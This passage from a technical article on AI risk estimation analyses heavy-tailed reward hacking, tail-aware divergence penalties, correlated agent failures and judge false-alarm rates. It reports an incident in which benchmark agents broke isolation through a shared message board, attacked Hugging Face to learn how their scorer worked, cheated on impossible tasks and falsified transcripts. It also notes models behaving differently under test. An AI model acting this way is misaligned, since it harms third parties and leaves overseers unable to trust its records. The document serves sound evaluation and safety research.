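where P is the probability under the original model. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, the average reward can be as high as one likes. For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the divergence doesn't vanish. The average of a light-tailed utility, by contrast, can't move far when the divergence is close to zero.

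Suppose the original model's reward follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and standard deviation 1. A policy that produces rewards above 100 in 1% of replies raises the average by 1.5, with a divergence from the original model of about 0.1. A second policy that produces rewards above 10,000 in one reply out of 10,000 raises it by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.002. If the reward were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, this rise would require a divergence of at least 1.1. The second policy would be hard to detect by testing because it behaves like the original model in 9,999 replies out of 10,000.

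The result is very different when the error is light-tailed and independent of the utility. Kwa and colleagues state that if utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty then raises the average utility without limit. This is too broad as printed, because it fails for some light tails. The table shows the average utility of outputs with a given reward, when utility is Gaussian with mean 0 and both utility and error have standard deviation 1:

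| Reward | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

With Gaussian error, half of any extra reward is real utility. With Student-t error, a very high reward is nearly always due to error, so selecting for it eventually brings the average utility back to 0. With Laplace error, utility stops rising at about 1.4, even though the Laplace distribution is light-tailed. Utility is certain to keep rising only if the error's tail falls faster than every exponential. Kwa and colleagues require this condition in a separate theorem about selecting outputs above a reward threshold.

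### Real reward models

The result for one reward model, Starling 7B, was ambiguous on the random text described earlier. Kwa and colleagues also used Starling 7B to score 16,000 replies written by Llama 7B-chat, which is closer to how developers use reward models. These scores were approximately Gaussian, as were a smaller reward model's scores for random text.

Kwa and colleagues then searched for text with an unusually high reward. The best text they found scored only 1.9 above the average, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain about 0.02 in average reward. (They report 0.026, which doesn't match their other figures.) With the same divergence, a policy could instead draw every reply from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's replies. The search found nothing like the enormous rewards at a small divergence that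 catastrophic Goodhart requires.

These results are reassuring about the two small reward models tested, but they don't settle the general question. The tests measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also expect error and utility to be dependent in practice. They use this to explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that too much optimisation against small reward models lowered true quality, even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

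One of their examples shows how dependence can matter. Utility is a standard Gaussian, and the reward is exact unless utility is between −1 and 1, where the error is Gaussian with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and zero on average at every level of utility. But the highest rewards come almost entirely from outputs of middling quality, so the average utility approaches 1 and rises no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but high rewards favour the upper end of the middling range.)

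El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed, and gave an example of harmful over-optimisation with a heavy-tailed discrepancy. The example from Kwa and colleagues is a good reason not to read the light-tailed result as a guarantee that utility keeps rising.

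Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with Rényi divergence, which increases much faster when a policy makes very rare outputs common. For order 2, it is the logarithm of the average of (new probability/old probability)² over outputs from the original model. The first Student-t policy above has a KL divergence of 0.1 and a Rényi divergence of about 6. The more extreme one has a smaller KL divergence, 0.002, but a larger Rényi divergence, about 11.

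In experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties limited the growth of the reward's tail and kept reward closer to true quality than a KL penalty did. The accompanying guarantees cover tails that fall like e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which includes some heavy tails but not power laws.

A simpler remedy is to bound the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can cause other problems when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with a bounded reward has no incentive to avoid the largest losses.

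### Agents that fail together

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that the agents act independently, which may not hold even if neither the inputs nor the policy changes. This assumption failed badly in July 2026, after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated what followed.

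*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them used a message board that one agent had set up in a shared software repository. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

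The attackers were 58% of the agents on the board, and 2.3% of all agents if OpenAI launched 30,000. Neither figure is the probability that an agent working alone would attack Hugging Face, because hundreds of agents switched to the attack after one had found a way to extract data from the company's servers and another had reproduced it. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined.

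The agents also had several causes of failure in common. About 95% of those involved were copies of one internal model. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. (Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, so the exact counts are uncertain.)

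Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 probability of an unsafe action. In one case, they act independently. In the other, a shared cause, such as a leaked password, affects all of them in one deployment out of 500. Each agent acts unsafely with probability 1/2 when the shared cause is present and never when it is absent. Each agent's overall probability is still 1/500 × 1/2, or 1 in 1,000.

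| Unsafe actions among 1,000 agents | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 22 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.2% |
| Chance of at least 100 | practically zero | 0.2% |

The shared cause makes an incident about 300 times less likely, but each incident involves about 500 agents instead of one or two. Someone who can repair single failures but not hundreds at once should much prefer independent failures, even though the expected number of failures is the same.

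Much weaker dependence also matters at this scale. The correction for clustered prompts applies to agents too, so with n agents and a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as under independence. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.01, that factor is about 11.

To check for dependence, the evaluator can run groups of agents with the same shared tools they will have in deployment and compare the number of unsafe actions across groups. If the variance of these counts is much larger than their mean, the agents are not failing independently. For a shared cause, each group counts as one trial. By the rule of three, the evaluator would need about 1,500 groups without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the condition in the example occurs less than once in 500 deployments. Few evaluators could run that many, so limiting what agents share is probably more useful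 than measuring the risk precisely.

### The judge's error rate

An estimate also depends on how the evaluator recognises an unsafe action. If a judge detects a share s of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the proportion it flags is

sp + f(1 − p).

As the true rate of unsafe replies, p, shrinks, the share of replies the judge flags approaches its false-alarm rate, f, rather than zero. Suppose p is one in a million, f is 1 in 1,000, and the judge misses nothing. A million replies will then produce about 1,000 false alarms and one true detection, so treating the flagged share as the risk overestimates it about a thousandfold.

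Subtracting the false alarms is not practical. Their number varies by about 32 from one million replies to the next, which hides a single real case. Even if the evaluator knew f exactly, they would need about 4 billion replies for the real cases to exceed the noise by two standard deviations. Importance sampling doesn't remove the floor, because false alarms also enter its estimates.

The best check is to have people read the flagged replies, which is feasible for 1,000 replies but not for a million. A second automatic judge with the same error rate would reduce the false alarms to about one in a million replies, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. If both judges misread the same kind of reply, the second would remove few false alarms.

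Reading flagged replies doesn't reveal the unsafe ones that the judge missed. To estimate s, the evaluator can give the judge known unsafe replies and count how many it detects, though these may be easier to recognise than the ones that matter. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could behave harmfully without being detected. The Alignment Research Center distinguishes a detector that rarely catches such actions from one that never does. A small chance of detection still leaves a probability to estimate, but if that chance is zero, a dangerous model can have the same measured risk as a safe one.

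The record that the judge reads can also be wrong. In the ExploitGym runs, agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler alterations. Evaluators should therefore keep logs that the agents cannot reach and compare them with the transcripts.

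A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, in which case even a perfect judge measures only its behaviour during tests.
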